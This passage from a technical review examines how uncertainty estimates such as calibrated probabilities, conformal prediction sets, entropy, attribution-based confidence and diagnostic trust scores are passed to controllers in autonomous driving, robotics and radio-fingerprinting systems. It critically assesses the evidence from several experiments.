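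The search in step 1 is hard. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration needs little data but is computationally inefficient even with two actions. Zhao and colleagues used an approximation that can be optimised gradually.

A well-calibrated probability can also be the wrong one to act on if the controller has other information. Hullman and colleagues discuss this for doctors who can examine the patient, but it also applies to a car with radar. Suppose the classifier gives many images an obstacle probability of 0.03, which is right on average. In 5% of these cases the radar also returns an echo, and half of those cases contain an obstacle. Of the remaining 95%, only 0.5% contain one. The car should brake in the first group and drive on in the second, but a controller that used only the camera's probability would brake every time.

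### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction does not try to make the probabilities right. It turns any score into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen frequency. The common version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. **Calibration data.** Set aside n labelled images that the network did not train on, and choose an error rate α.
2. **Scores.** For each image, compute how badly the true label fits. A simple choice is one minus the softmax value of the true label.
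3. **Threshold.** Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. **Prediction set.** For a new image, compute the score of every possible label and keep those at or below the threshold.

With nine calibration images and α = 0.2, the threshold is the eighth-smallest score. If the scores are 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.70 and 0.95, the threshold is 0.70, and the prediction set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.30. An image with 0.55 for "vehicle", 0.35 for "animal" and 0.10 for "clear road" gets the set {vehicle, animal}.

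The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration images and the new image carries no information. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. In eight of the ten, it is no larger than the eighth-smallest calibration score, so the set contains the true label at least 80% of the time. The softmax values do not need to be calibrated. A poor score gives larger sets but the same coverage.

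A smaller α requires more calibration images. With fewer than 99, no finite threshold can guarantee 99% coverage (α = 0.01), so every prediction set has to contain every label.

Coverage is an average over inputs and over possible calibration sets. If 95% of images are clear and their sets always contain the true label, a system can reach 95% coverage even if its sets miss the true label on every foggy image. Hullman and colleagues point out that researchers sometimes misread the guarantee as applying to each patient. No method can provide useful coverage for every input without further assumptions. Some variants guarantee coverage within groups that the engineer names in advance, such as fog or night, but they need more data.

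The guarantee also no longer holds when the new images differ from the calibration images. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) warns that the single-label version of conformal prediction can return very high confidence for an input unlike anything in the training data.

### Choosing an action from a set

The same work on safety cases suggests that a car could follow a planned path if nothing in the prediction set conflicts with it. Kiyani and colleagues give a more general rule, which is to choose the action whose worst outcome across the labels in the set is least bad. They proved this is the best policy for someone who wants a good result with a stated probability and does not mind how bad the remaining cases are.

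For a braking system, those remaining cases may be the crashes. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore minimise the worst average cost that is consistent with the coverage guarantee:

$$L(a) = \ell_{\text{in}}(a) + \alpha \max\left(0,\; \ell_{\text{out}}(a) - \ell_{\text{in}}(a)\right)$$

Here ℓ_in is the highest loss of action a for any label in the set, and ℓ_out is the highest for any label outside it. Suppose the set contains only "no obstacle". Under Kiyani and colleagues' rule, the car drives on, since this has zero loss if the road is clear. Under Wang and Dobriban's rule, driving on has a loss of 50α and braking has a loss of 1, so the car brakes if α is above 0.02. With these losses, a car following this rule always brakes at 95% coverage (α = 0.05), even when the set rules out an obstacle.

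Wang and Dobriban derived the formula for sets that have the stated coverage on every input. Real sets do not have this property, and they tested the formula on ordinary sets. On chest X-rays, their method and the earlier one behaved similarly when the penalties for different errors were of the same order. When they penalized severe errors ten times as heavily, their method almost eliminated the worst mistakes, while the earlier one performed much worse at larger values of α. A toy driving test on dashcam images gave a similar result once α passed about 0.03.

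In the X-ray test with the original loss values, acting directly on calibrated probabilities gave the lowest average loss but led to many more of the worst mistakes. This is a reason to prefer probabilities to sets for an engineer whose loss values reflect their real priorities and who cares only about the average.

### Traffic signs and a wall-following robot

*Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) uses conformal sets to decide when to trust a classifier. If the set has one label, the monitor accepts that label. If it has several, the monitor raises an alarm and a person has to step in. If it is empty, the monitor reports that no label fits, which may mean the input is unfamiliar.

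The monitor was tested on photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign and on a robot that follows a wall. The robot's network reads 24 ultrasound sensors and chooses one of four movements. To score a candidate label, the monitor finds the 15 training examples with the most similar features and counts how many have a different label.

| Task | Chosen error rate | Sets without the true label | Sets with several labels |
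|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 1% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Traffic signs | 2% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Robot | 1% | 0.9% | 63% |
| Robot | 2% | 1.3% | 51.4% |

The measured error rates were close to the chosen ones on both tasks, but the robot would have needed help more than half the time. Its network was right on only 86.8% of test examples, compared with 96.5% for the signs, and conformal prediction does not make the network itself more accurate. When Boursinos and Koutsoukos instead chose the smallest error rate that gave no sets with several labels, the robot's sets were wrong 16.5% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the network without conformal prediction.

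The error rate among accepted predictions can also be higher than the chosen rate. At the 1% setting, at most 37% of the robot's sets had a single label. If all the errors were in those sets, about 2.4% of the accepted predictions would have been wrong.

The choice of score strongly affects the number of alarms. On traffic signs at the 1% setting, a score based on the softmax margin gave several labels for 7.1% of images, twice as many as the comparison with neighbours. A follow-up, *Assurance Monitoring of Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Inductive Conformal Prediction* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2021), trained networks to place examples of the same class close together. With a score based on the distance to each class average, this training cut the robot's alarms at the 2% setting from 55.9% to 13.4%. But with the neighbour-based score at the 1% setting, the same training raised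 alarms on traffic signs from 0.1% to 7.4%.

They do not specify how a system should use a set with several labels. For some sets, the rule of preparing for the worst label is easy to apply. One of their test images shows a 60 km/h speed limit. At a very low error rate, its set contains 50, 60 and 80, so a car that keeps to 50 km/h obeys all three limits.

### Combining video frames

Several frames of the same object should be more informative than one, but treating them as independent can overstate the gain. Suppose a cow and an empty road are equally likely, and the classifier gives "cow" a calibrated probability of 0.9 in each of ten frames. Each frame alone gives odds of 9 to 1 in favor of a cow. If the frames were independent given the true class, the odds would multiply to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1.

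But a shadow that looks like a cow in one frame will probably look like a cow in the next. If the ten frames were exact copies, the odds would still be 9 to 1, and the chance of error would be 10%. For cases in between, a simple model treats the evidence from each frame as normally distributed, with the same correlation ρ between the errors of any two frames. The combined odds O then satisfy

$$\log O = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log O_i}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

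where O_i is the odds from frame i alone.

| Correlation between frames | Combined odds from ten frames |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 billion to 1 |
| 0.1 | 105,000 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 54 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 11 to 1 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the odds could never exceed 81 to 1, however many frames the camera recorded.

Video also undermines the conformal guarantee. Boursinos and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Improving Prediction Confidence in Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, tested a traffic-sign monitor with a chosen error rate of 1.7%. The actual rate was 1.7% on randomly selected frames but 5.6% on complete clips held out of training. They attribute the difference to the dependence between frames and note that errors are most common early in a clip, when the sign is far away and blurred. But the random frames presumably included early ones too. A more likely cause is that the random frames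 came from the same clips as the training and calibration images, so the network had already seen almost identical pictures. If the 2020 test also split its images at random, its error rates may be too low for the same reason.

Their remedy is to wait until k frames in a row give the same single label. For most settings, a larger k reduced errors but delayed the decision. At 30 frames a second, waiting for ten frames takes a third of a second, during which a car at 15 m/s travels 5 metres. When the chosen error rate was below 0.3%, the system never reached a decision.

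Waiting for k frames to agree does not by itself give a known error rate, because the same shadow can cause the same error in all of them. An engineer can get a known error rate by treating each clip as a single example, which means applying the whole procedure to labelled clips, recording one score per clip and setting the conformal threshold from those scores. The frames within a clip can then depend on each other in any way, as long as the clips are exchangeable. This method needs more data, since 3,000 frames in clips of 30 provide only 100 calibration examples, barely enough for a 1% error rate.

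## Experiments that pass uncertainty to driving and robot controllers

In *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) programmed a racing car at Oxford Brookes University to slow down in steps as its classifier became less certain.

### A racing car that slows when the layout is unclear

The car competes on tracks marked by coloured cones. Its main software locates the cones with a camera and a laser scanner, plans a path and requests a speed. A separate network uses the camera images to classify the layout of the track ahead. Just before the speed request reaches the motors, the software scales it down according to the entropy of that classification.

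The seven classes are straight (the track bends by less than 15°) and easy, medium and hard turns to the left and right, divided at 35° and 60°. Manchingal and colleagues used 735 images for training and validation and 184 for testing. They compared an ordinary convolutional network, a Bayesian network and a random-set network, which can assign probability to groups of classes. They also tried a simpler task with only straight, left and right classes.

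| Network | Accuracy, seven classes | Accuracy, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 81.1% |
| Bayesian | 56.5% | 82.6% |
| Random-set | 75.5% | 87.5% |

On the seven-class task, the random-set network classified 14 more test images correctly than the ordinary one. Most of its errors confused similar turns, such as an easy right and a medium right. Its entropy also rose clearly on a further 268 images with fallen cones, randomly placed cones or confusing turns, so the team chose it for the car. The speed rule has five levels:

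| Entropy | Share of requested speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | 0 |

These thresholds only make sense in bits. With seven classes, the highest possible entropy is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. With natural logarithms it is 1.95, and the car would never slow down. (One passage in the paper gives entropies of about 2.5 in natural units, which is impossible for seven classes.)

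The thresholds are high even if entropy is measured in bits. The car keeps its full requested speed when the network splits its probability equally between a hard left and a hard right (1 bit), or equally among four classes (2 bits). Five equally likely classes reduce the speed to 80%, and six reduce it to 60%. The car stops only when the probability is spread almost evenly over all seven classes. Entropy also doesn't depend on what the classes mean, so the rule treats doubt between left and right the same as doubt between an easy left and a medium left. An expected-cost rule could distinguish these cases.

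Manchingal and colleagues recorded the requested speed and the scaled speed during two drives. On an ordinary track, the two speeds nearly matched for the first 35 seconds. Brief spikes in entropy then caused slight slowdowns, and from about 50 to 80 seconds, in tighter or more ambiguous sections, the car sometimes almost stopped. On a track with fallen and randomly placed cones, entropy often exceeded 2.6, and the scaled speed stayed well below the requested speed and frequently dropped close to zero.

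The traces show that the rule worked as programmed on a real car, but not that it made the car safer, because both speeds in each graph come from the same drive. The researchers report no drive with the rule switched off and no comparison of crashes or lap times. The near-stops on the ordinary track must have added time, and it is unclear whether they prevented anything. Since entropy was highest in tight sections, a rule that slowed the car for sharp turns might have produced similar traces.

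### What a random-set network outputs

An ordinary classifier divides its probability among single classes. Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues (2023), in *Random-Set Neural Networks*, train a network to assign some of it to sets of classes instead. If m(A) is the mass assigned to set A, the network's belief in A is the total mass of all the sets inside it:

$$\text{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B \subseteq A} m(B)$$

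To get one probability per class, the method shares each set's mass equally among its members. The result is the pignistic probability:

$$\text{BetP}(c) = \sum_{A \ni c} \frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

Suppose the network assigns a mass of 0.5 to {medium left}, 0.4 to {medium left, hard left} and 0.1 to {straight}. The pignistic probabilities are 0.7 for medium left, 0.2 for hard left and 0.1 for straight. The masses also give a range of probabilities for each class. The probability of medium left is at least 0.5, and could be as high as 0.9 if all the mass it shares with hard left belongs to it. The width of this range, 0.4, is a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

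An ordinary network with softmax values of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 has the same entropy, 1.16 bits, but gives no range. The racing car's speed rule uses only the entropy of the pignistic probabilities, so it ignores the extra information that a random-set network provides. The random-set network may still be worth using for its accuracy.

During training, the target is 1 for every set that contains the true class and 0 for every other set. The number of non-empty sets grows from 127 for seven classes to about 10³⁰ for 100 classes, so the method keeps every single-class set and adds only the sets whose classes overlap most in feature space. It adds 20 of these sets for CIFAR-10.

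On CIFAR-10, the random-set network reached an accuracy of 93.5%, compared with 92.1% for an ordinary network and 92.7% for an ensemble of five. Its ECE was 0.048, the same as the ensemble's and lower than the ordinary network's 0.067. It was also slightly better at separating CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, with an AUROC of 94.9%, compared with 93.1% for the ordinary network and 93.8% for the ensemble. On an ordinary track, though, a speed rule would need entropy to pick out errors on familiar images.

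*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on random-set networks, points out that these networks, like softmax, cannot express that none of the known classes applies. When cones are scattered at random and form no track, the racing car therefore slows down only if its network happens to spread its belief widely across the seven layouts.

### Class uncertainty and the movements of other vehicles

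A planner also needs to know where other road users will go, which depends partly on what they are. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two networks that predict these movements. Trajectron++ uses each road user's position and motion. HAICU has the same basic design but also uses class probabilities, such as 0.6 for a cyclist and 0.4 for a pedestrian.

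Both predictors output several possible futures, each with a mean position μ and a covariance Σ, which describes how far the true position may be from the mean in each direction. The planner draws an ellipse around the mean:

$$(y-\mu)^T\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu) \leq \beta$$

Here y is a possible position of the other vehicle's centre, and β sets the probability that the ellipse contains the true centre. The planner enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles and plans a route that stays outside it. If the predictor overstates its uncertainty, the ellipse is too large and rules out more of the road.

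Shah and colleagues ran the planner in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulation in which other vehicles react to the car. As a baseline, they also gave it predictions that every vehicle would keep its current velocity. These are the results when the planner looked eight seconds ahead:

| Measure | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress relative to an expert driver | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
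| Time to collision | 2.52 s | 1.19 s | 1.69 s |
| Average position error, best of five predictions | 5.70 m | 4.71 m | 3.87 m |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
| ECE | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

HAICU clearly outperforms Trajectron++, but its lead over the baseline is uncertain. Their scores of 0.79 and 0.72 each have a standard error of 0.04, so the gap between them is only slightly larger than its own standard error.

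The more serious problem is that nuPlan contains no class probabilities. Shah and colleagues trained both predictors on a different dataset that includes them, but during the driving test HAICU could not receive the input that distinguishes it from Trajectron++. Its advantage must come from what it learned in training or from chance differences between the two trained networks. The test gives no direct evidence that passing class uncertainty to a predictor on the road improves driving.

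ECE does not explain the result either. At eight seconds, it was the same for HAICU and Trajectron++. At three seconds, HAICU had the worst ECE of the three predictors (0.19, against 0.17 and 0.08) but the best driving score (0.72, against 0.64 and 0.70). Shah and colleagues argue that negative log-likelihood, which penalises a predictor for giving the true path a low probability, is a better guide than position error. This fits the comparison between HAICU and Trajectron++, but the constant-velocity baseline had by far the worst negative log-likelihood and still drove better than Trajectron++ at both horizons.

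The size of the ellipses may explain part of this. The average entropy of the predicted positions was 2.74 for HAICU and 4.61 for Trajectron++. For a two-dimensional normal distribution, a difference of 1.87 means that Trajectron++'s ellipses typically had about e^1.87, or 6.5, times the area. Ellipses that large would block much more of the road, which is consistent with the car making little progress.

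Shah and colleagues then multiplied the covariances by a constant before passing them to the planner. The table shows the driving scores:

| Covariance multiplied by | HAICU | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| 1/3 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Dividing the covariance by three shrinks the ellipse to 58% of its width. With this scaling, HAICU's score rose from 0.73 to 0.77, which suggests that its uncertainty estimates had been too large, but the rise is smaller than the standard error of the difference. (HAICU scored 0.79 in the main test without scaling, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) Progress increased from 0.60 to 0.68, while time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.35 seconds, so the higher score came with a smaller safety margin.

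The evidence that overstating uncertainty does harm is stronger, since tripling HAICU's covariances lowered its score to 0.64. But Trajectron++ scored only 0.58 even with its ellipses at a quarter of their original area, so its predictions were probably also in the wrong places.

### Uncertainty that can change the plan

The racing car slows down for any uncertainty above its threshold, whether or not resolving that uncertainty would affect its route. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, argue that a system should respond only to uncertainty that could change its plan.

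Their system, SIGMA, applies this idea to a car that can send an image to a larger model in the cloud. Each query takes time and money, so the car first estimates the expected planning gain:

$$\text{EPG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J(C_{\text{base}}) - J(C)}{J(C_{\text{base}})}\right]$$

Here J is the cost of the best plan for a given scene, which includes penalties for deviating from the intended path and changing the controls abruptly. C_base is a cautious version of the scene in which uncertain obstacles are larger, and C is a plausible version of the actual scene. The car samples many such plausible versions and plans a route through each. It queries the cloud if the expected gain sufficiently outweighs the cost and delay of a query and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

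Suppose the cautious scene requires a detour with a cost of 10, and there is a 50% chance that the car could pass the obstacle directly at a cost of 6. The expected gain is 0.5 × (10 − 6)/10 = 0.2. If the same uncertainty concerns an object on the far side of the road, every version of the scene gives the same plan and the gain is 0.

This formula is better at finding unnecessary caution than at finding hidden danger, because it compares the best plan for each scene without measuring how the current plan would fare if the scene were different. Suppose the car is planning for a clear road and its plan has a cost of 5, but there might be an obstacle that would raise the cost of the best plan to 8. The formula gives that possibility a gain of −0.6, although learning about the obstacle could prevent a crash. Starting from a cautious scene reduces this problem for objects the car has detected,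 but not for those it has missed.

SIGMA also uses confidence to decide which objects might need the cloud's help, flagging detections with a confidence below 0.8. In a test on object types that were new to the car's detector, this flagged 61% of their detections. The rest had scores high enough to pass as familiar.

Chen and colleagues tested SIGMA in the CARLA driving simulator against a car that never used the cloud and one that queried it at fixed intervals. On a 110-metre route with four unfamiliar objects, the average times over ten runs were:

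| Method | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| No cloud queries | 25.94 s |
| Query every 5 seconds | 24.09 s |
| Query every 5.5 seconds | 23.53 s |
| SIGMA | 22.35 s |

SIGMA made two queries, while the car that queried every 5 seconds made four. Changing the fixed interval by half a second reduced SIGMA's advantage by about a third, so the result depends partly on where the obstacles happened to be.

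In a second test with 30 runs per setting, SIGMA was slightly slower than fixed-interval queries when the route had zero or one unfamiliar objects. With two, it was faster (45.4 seconds against 47.6) and its success rate was over 6 percentage points higher (about two runs out of 30). The largest gain came at a crossroads, where SIGMA queried the cloud while following an unfamiliar vehicle, then overtook the vehicle and finished in 17.3 seconds, compared with 23.4 for fixed-interval queries.

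These results show that well-timed queries can beat a fixed schedule. The comparison does not test the central claim, because it included no car that queried the cloud whenever perception was uncertain. Such a car might have queried at many of the same moments. The cloud detector had also been trained on every object type in the dataset, including those new to the car, so a query was more likely to help than it would be with an object unknown to both.

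### Confidence in robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model is a single network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands, so it has no separate classifier whose score could go to a planner. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) examines whether the probabilities the model assigns to its chosen commands can serve as a confidence score for the whole task.

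Several of these models choose each part of a movement, such as wrist rotation or gripper opening, from a list of options with softmax probabilities. Zollo and Zemel average the probabilities of the chosen options and treat the result as the chance that the robot will complete its task. The average can be high even when the model is unsure about one part. If six parts have a probability of 0.99 and the seventh has 0.20, the average is 0.88.

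The experiments covered four models in simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate, with 500 trials for each set of tasks. Including compressed versions of one model, there were 22 combinations of model and task set. OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to have a lower ECE where they succeeded more often. The pattern was weaker for UniVLA and NORA. One possible reason is that these two models output compressed codes for movements, and the probability of a code may be less closely related to success.

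OpenVLA's confidence became much better calibrated between the start of a task and about halfway through, when the gap between successful and failed trials was also usually largest. Calibration then stopped improving or got worse. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may assign a high probability to its next movement even though the task can no longer succeed.

Zollo and Zemel tried two corrections that leave the robot's movements unchanged. The first averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which reduced ECE by up to about 40% for OpenVLA. The second rescales the probability for each part of the movement separately before averaging:

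$$\tilde{c} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\alpha_d p_d + \beta_d)}}$$

Here p_d is the probability of the chosen option for part d of the movement, D is the number of parts, and α_d and β_d are constants fitted to trials with known outcomes. Calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between parts, and correcting each part separately lowered ECE by almost 20% in some cases.

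They also sketched a rule that would stop the robot when its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper was touching an object or within a few inches of one. The rule would have stopped the robot before it knocked over a wine bottle in one trial, but would have interrupted a grasp that went on to succeed in another. No robot ran the rule, and it measures progress as a share of the trial's final length, which a robot cannot know in advance. The threshold also marks about 10% of trials as doubtful at each stage, regardless of how many will fail.

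### Separating uncertainty from other changes

An experiment that measures the effect of passing uncertainty to a controller should change only what the controller receives. *Predictive Control for Driving under Uncertain Road Geometry Estimated from Onboard Vision* (2025) comes close. It runs the same controller with a single estimate of the road's centreline and with several sampled estimates, from ten starting positions each. With several samples, the car drove more cautiously, staying closer to the estimated centreline and away from places where a perception error could take it off the track.

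Other experiments change several things at once. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, report leading results on a benchmark of recorded driving scenes for a system that estimates, for every point on a map, the probability p that a car can drive there. It then computes a safety score

$$S = p(1-H) + 0.5H$$

where H is the entropy of p in bits. The system judges each possible route by its lowest S. But H depends only on p, and the formula can be rewritten as S − 0.5 = (p − 0.5)(1 − H), which always rises with p. Adding the entropy therefore never changes which route looks safest, only how strongly the system prefers it. Ryu and colleagues also trained the system to follow lanes, which could account for some of the improvement.

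In *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025), simulated cars share what they see and how confident they are. The driving score was 48.9% without communication and only 52.4% when the cars shared observations, but it rose to 78.8% when they also merged their detections using calibrated confidence. The amount of data sent was the same with and without merging, so this is fairly good evidence that merging helps. The experiment does not separate the effect of the confidence scores from the effect of combining several reports of the same object. The merging rule keeps the higher of two confidences, so one car's false detection at 0.95 overrides another car's confidence of 0.40 in the same detection.

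| Experiment | What changed besides the uncertainty passed on |
|---|---|
| Road centrelines | Nothing apparent |
| Shah and colleagues, scaled covariances | Nothing |
| Shah and colleagues, two predictors | Training inputs and predicted positions |
| *SUPER-AD* | Perception training and lane-following |
| *UNCAP*, merging step | How cars combine their observations |
| SIGMA | When the car gets help from a larger model |
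| Racing car | No comparison drive |

These driving experiments used simulators, recorded scenes or closed tracks, and Bhatt and colleagues list a test with a real fleet as future work. A more informative experiment with the racing car would need no new hardware: the team could drive the same course with the real entropy values, with those values shuffled in time, and with a constant reduction to the same average speed. If the car hit fewer cones only with the real values, the benefit would come from slowing down at the right moments and not just from driving more slowly.

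## Explanations and stated confidence as additional outputs

The controllers in the driving and robot experiments received probabilities, entropies or predicted positions. Dreossi and colleagues wanted systems to use explanations too. For an image classifier, the usual explanation is an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the label. A person looking at the map for a "cow" label can see that the influential pixels lie on a fence. A braking controller cannot interpret 150,000 numbers this way, so it needs a quantity it can compare with a threshold.

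### From an attribution map to a confidence score

Jha, Raj and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks*, turn the map into a single score by testing whether the label survives when the most influential pixels disappear. (Somesh Jha, a co-author of the 2018 proposal, is also a co-author here.) The method needs only the trained network, without training data or labelled examples:

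1. Compute each pixel's attribution to the logit of the predicted class.
2. Convert the attributions into probabilities that sum to one, so that influential pixels have high probabilities.
3. Make many copies of the image, and in each copy reset pixels chosen with these probabilities to a baseline value, such as black.
4. Run the network on the copies. The confidence score is the share of copies that keep the original label.

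One way to compute the attributions is integrated gradients, which follows the logit as the image changes gradually from the baseline b to the real image x:

$$A_j = (x_j - b_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(b + t(x-b))}{\partial x_j}\, dt$$

Here F is the logit and A_j is the attribution of pixel j. The attributions add up to F(x) − F(b), so they account for the whole difference between the two logits. With a black baseline, b is zero, and dividing A_j by x_j gives the average rate at which the logit changes with that pixel. Jha and colleagues use this ratio as an estimate of the logit's sensitivity to the pixel, and set the probabilities to

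$$P_j = \frac{|A_j / x_j|}{\sum_k |A_k / x_k|}$$

To see what this adds to softmax, suppose an image has four equally bright patches whose attributions add up to the score for "cow" minus the score for "not cow". Each altered copy of the image has one patch blanked out.

| Image | Attributions of the four patches | Lead | Softmax confidence | Share of copies that keep the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
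| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 0.982 | 1 |
| B | 5, −0.3, −0.4, −0.3 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.17 |

Softmax gives images A and B the same confidence. In image A, any three patches are enough to produce the label. In image B, the label depends almost entirely on the first patch, and blanking it changes the label's lead to −1. The method blanks that patch in 5 of every 6 copies, while random blanking would do so in 1 of 4. Kalita and Singh's consistency score added little to softmax because rotating or blurring an image moved the logits about as far for right predictions as for wrong ones. Removing the most influential pixels might better separate right predictions from wrong ones.

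It is less clear how many pixels to remove, and the score depends heavily on this choice. The probabilities sum to one, so if each pixel changes independently, a copy loses about one pixel on average, which would rarely change a photograph's label. The paper's illustrations remove the pixels with the top 0.2% or 4% of attributions.

When Jha and colleagues rotated handwritten digits by up to 50 degrees, the score fell along with accuracy. The score separated ordinary digits from unfamiliar images only moderately. A threshold of 0.85 would accept about 70% of the digits, but also 26% of images of letters and 19% of images of clothing. The score was also low for most of 1,000 photographs altered with a patch designed to cause an error. In one example, a banana patch made the network label a sailing boat "banana". Removing the most influential pixels often restored the correct label. None of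 the tests measures how well the score separates right from wrong predictions on ordinary photographs, where maximum softmax probability (MSP) is hardest to beat.

Jha and colleagues suggest that a low score could trigger a Simplex switch to a backup controller. In the braking system, this would probably work better for phantom cows than for missed ones. Blanking pixels can remove the evidence for a cow but will seldom make a cow appear, so a wrong "not cow" label would stay the same in nearly every copy and get a high score. A correctly labeled distant cow could also get a low score, because all the evidence for it lies in a few pixels.

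### Monitors built on attention maps

Another approach looks for unusual maps, without using altered copies. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes ThirdEye, a monitor that computes an attention map for each camera frame and reduces it to a "suspiciousness" score. One version of the score averages the values in the map. Another uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and rebuild its input, which tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. If the score passes a threshold, the monitor predicts that the driving system is about to fail. According to the same paper, such a monitor may be impractical on the road because computing the maps takes time.

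An unusual map indicates an unfamiliar situation, which is not the same as an error. If a network has learned to steer by the grass verge, its maps will highlight the verge on every drive, and the monitor will classify them as normal.

There is still little evidence for these monitors. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reports preliminary results in which saliency maps predicted failures better than an earlier method. It does not compare them with an uncertainty-based method, because the earlier study of that method had trained and tested it under very limited conditions. A review, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024), found that the great majority of methods that attach explanations to planning or prediction rely on attention. It criticises one risk-prediction system because the only evidence that attention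 helped was a single example.

### Whether a map reflects the computation

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. A saliency map can look sensible to a person without being faithful. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether maps depend on what the network has learned by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones. A faithful map should then change completely, because the network no longer recognises anything. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed, apparently because they mostly traced the edges in the image. Simple gradient maps did change.

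Attribution maps can also be unstable. Jha and colleagues cite work by Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showing that small changes to an image can alter its attributions, and acknowledge that this could make their own score vulnerable.

An unfaithful attribution map makes attribution-based confidence too high, which is the more dangerous error. If the map highlights pixels that the network ignores, removing them leaves the label unchanged, so the score is high. An engineer can check for this by also removing the same number of pixels at random. If removing the highlighted pixels changes the label no more often than removing random ones, the map has not identified the pixels the network depends on.

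### Filtering confident predictions with diagnostic evidence

A system can also collect several simple diagnostics whose meaning the engineer defines in advance. *TrustAgent-RFF* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for classifiers that identify a radio transmitter from tiny flaws in its hardware. Such classifiers often fail when the receiver, distance or day changes. Across 30 combinations of dataset and network, accuracy fell by an average of 38.7 percentage points under new conditions, and many wrong answers had high softmax confidence.

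TrustAgent-RFF leaves the classifier's label alone and collects up to four kinds of evidence about it:

- whether the label holds in 20 slightly altered copies of the signal;
- how typical the signal's features are of the predicted transmitter;
- how closely the recording conditions resemble those in the training data;
- whether basic statistics of the signal, such as its power, look normal.

A logistic regression combines the evidence with the softmax confidence into a trust score, and the system subtracts penalties for very unusual values before accepting, rejecting or deferring the prediction. A small language model chooses which diagnostic to run next but does not influence the score. The system must run all four diagnostics before it accepts or rejects any prediction with a confidence of at least 0.8.

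Liu and colleagues report that TrustAgent-RFF kept 59.5% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 and cut their error rate from 39.6% to 32.4%. These figures are plain averages over five datasets with very different results:

| Dataset | Share kept | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | 20.3% | 13.7% | 3.7% |
| WiSig | 28.4% | 45.4% | 22.2% |
| ORACLE | 51.4% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
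| LoRa | 99.3% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| NetSTAR | 98.1% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The system helped considerably on WiSig. On Bluetooth, the figures imply that about 84% of the predictions it discarded were correct, which is a serious drawback unless a false acceptance is very harmful. On ORACLE, it discarded almost half the predictions, and those were wrong about as often as the ones it kept. The LoRa figures cannot all be right, because discarding 0.7% of the predictions would lower the error rate only to 51.6% even if every discarded prediction was wrong.

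Any filter can reduce errors by accepting fewer predictions, so a comparison at equal coverage is fairer. In that comparison, the trust score still had a lower error rate than MSP, especially when the system accepted few predictions. No diagnostic was best in every case. Leaving out the comparison with the predicted transmitter raised the error rate on Bluetooth from 9.3% to 14.5%, and leaving out the altered copies raised it on WiSig from 18.9% to 26.0%. On LoRa, no omission changed the error rate by more than 0.6 points. Liu and colleagues point out that a signal from new conditions can lie well inside the region of a wrong class, where small alterations never change the label.

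The diagnostics increased the time per prediction from 1.84 to 29.27 milliseconds, mostly because of the altered copies. The higher figure probably excludes the language model's running time, since a model with 4 billion parameters could hardly choose several diagnostics in the added 27 milliseconds.

The accept-or-reject decision uses only the combined score, but the separate diagnostics could support different responses. A system could repeat a measurement if the signal statistics were abnormal, and unfamiliar recording conditions would be a reason to collect new training data. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating an abnormal statistic as proof of a particular physical cause.

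### Three kinds of confidence from a language model

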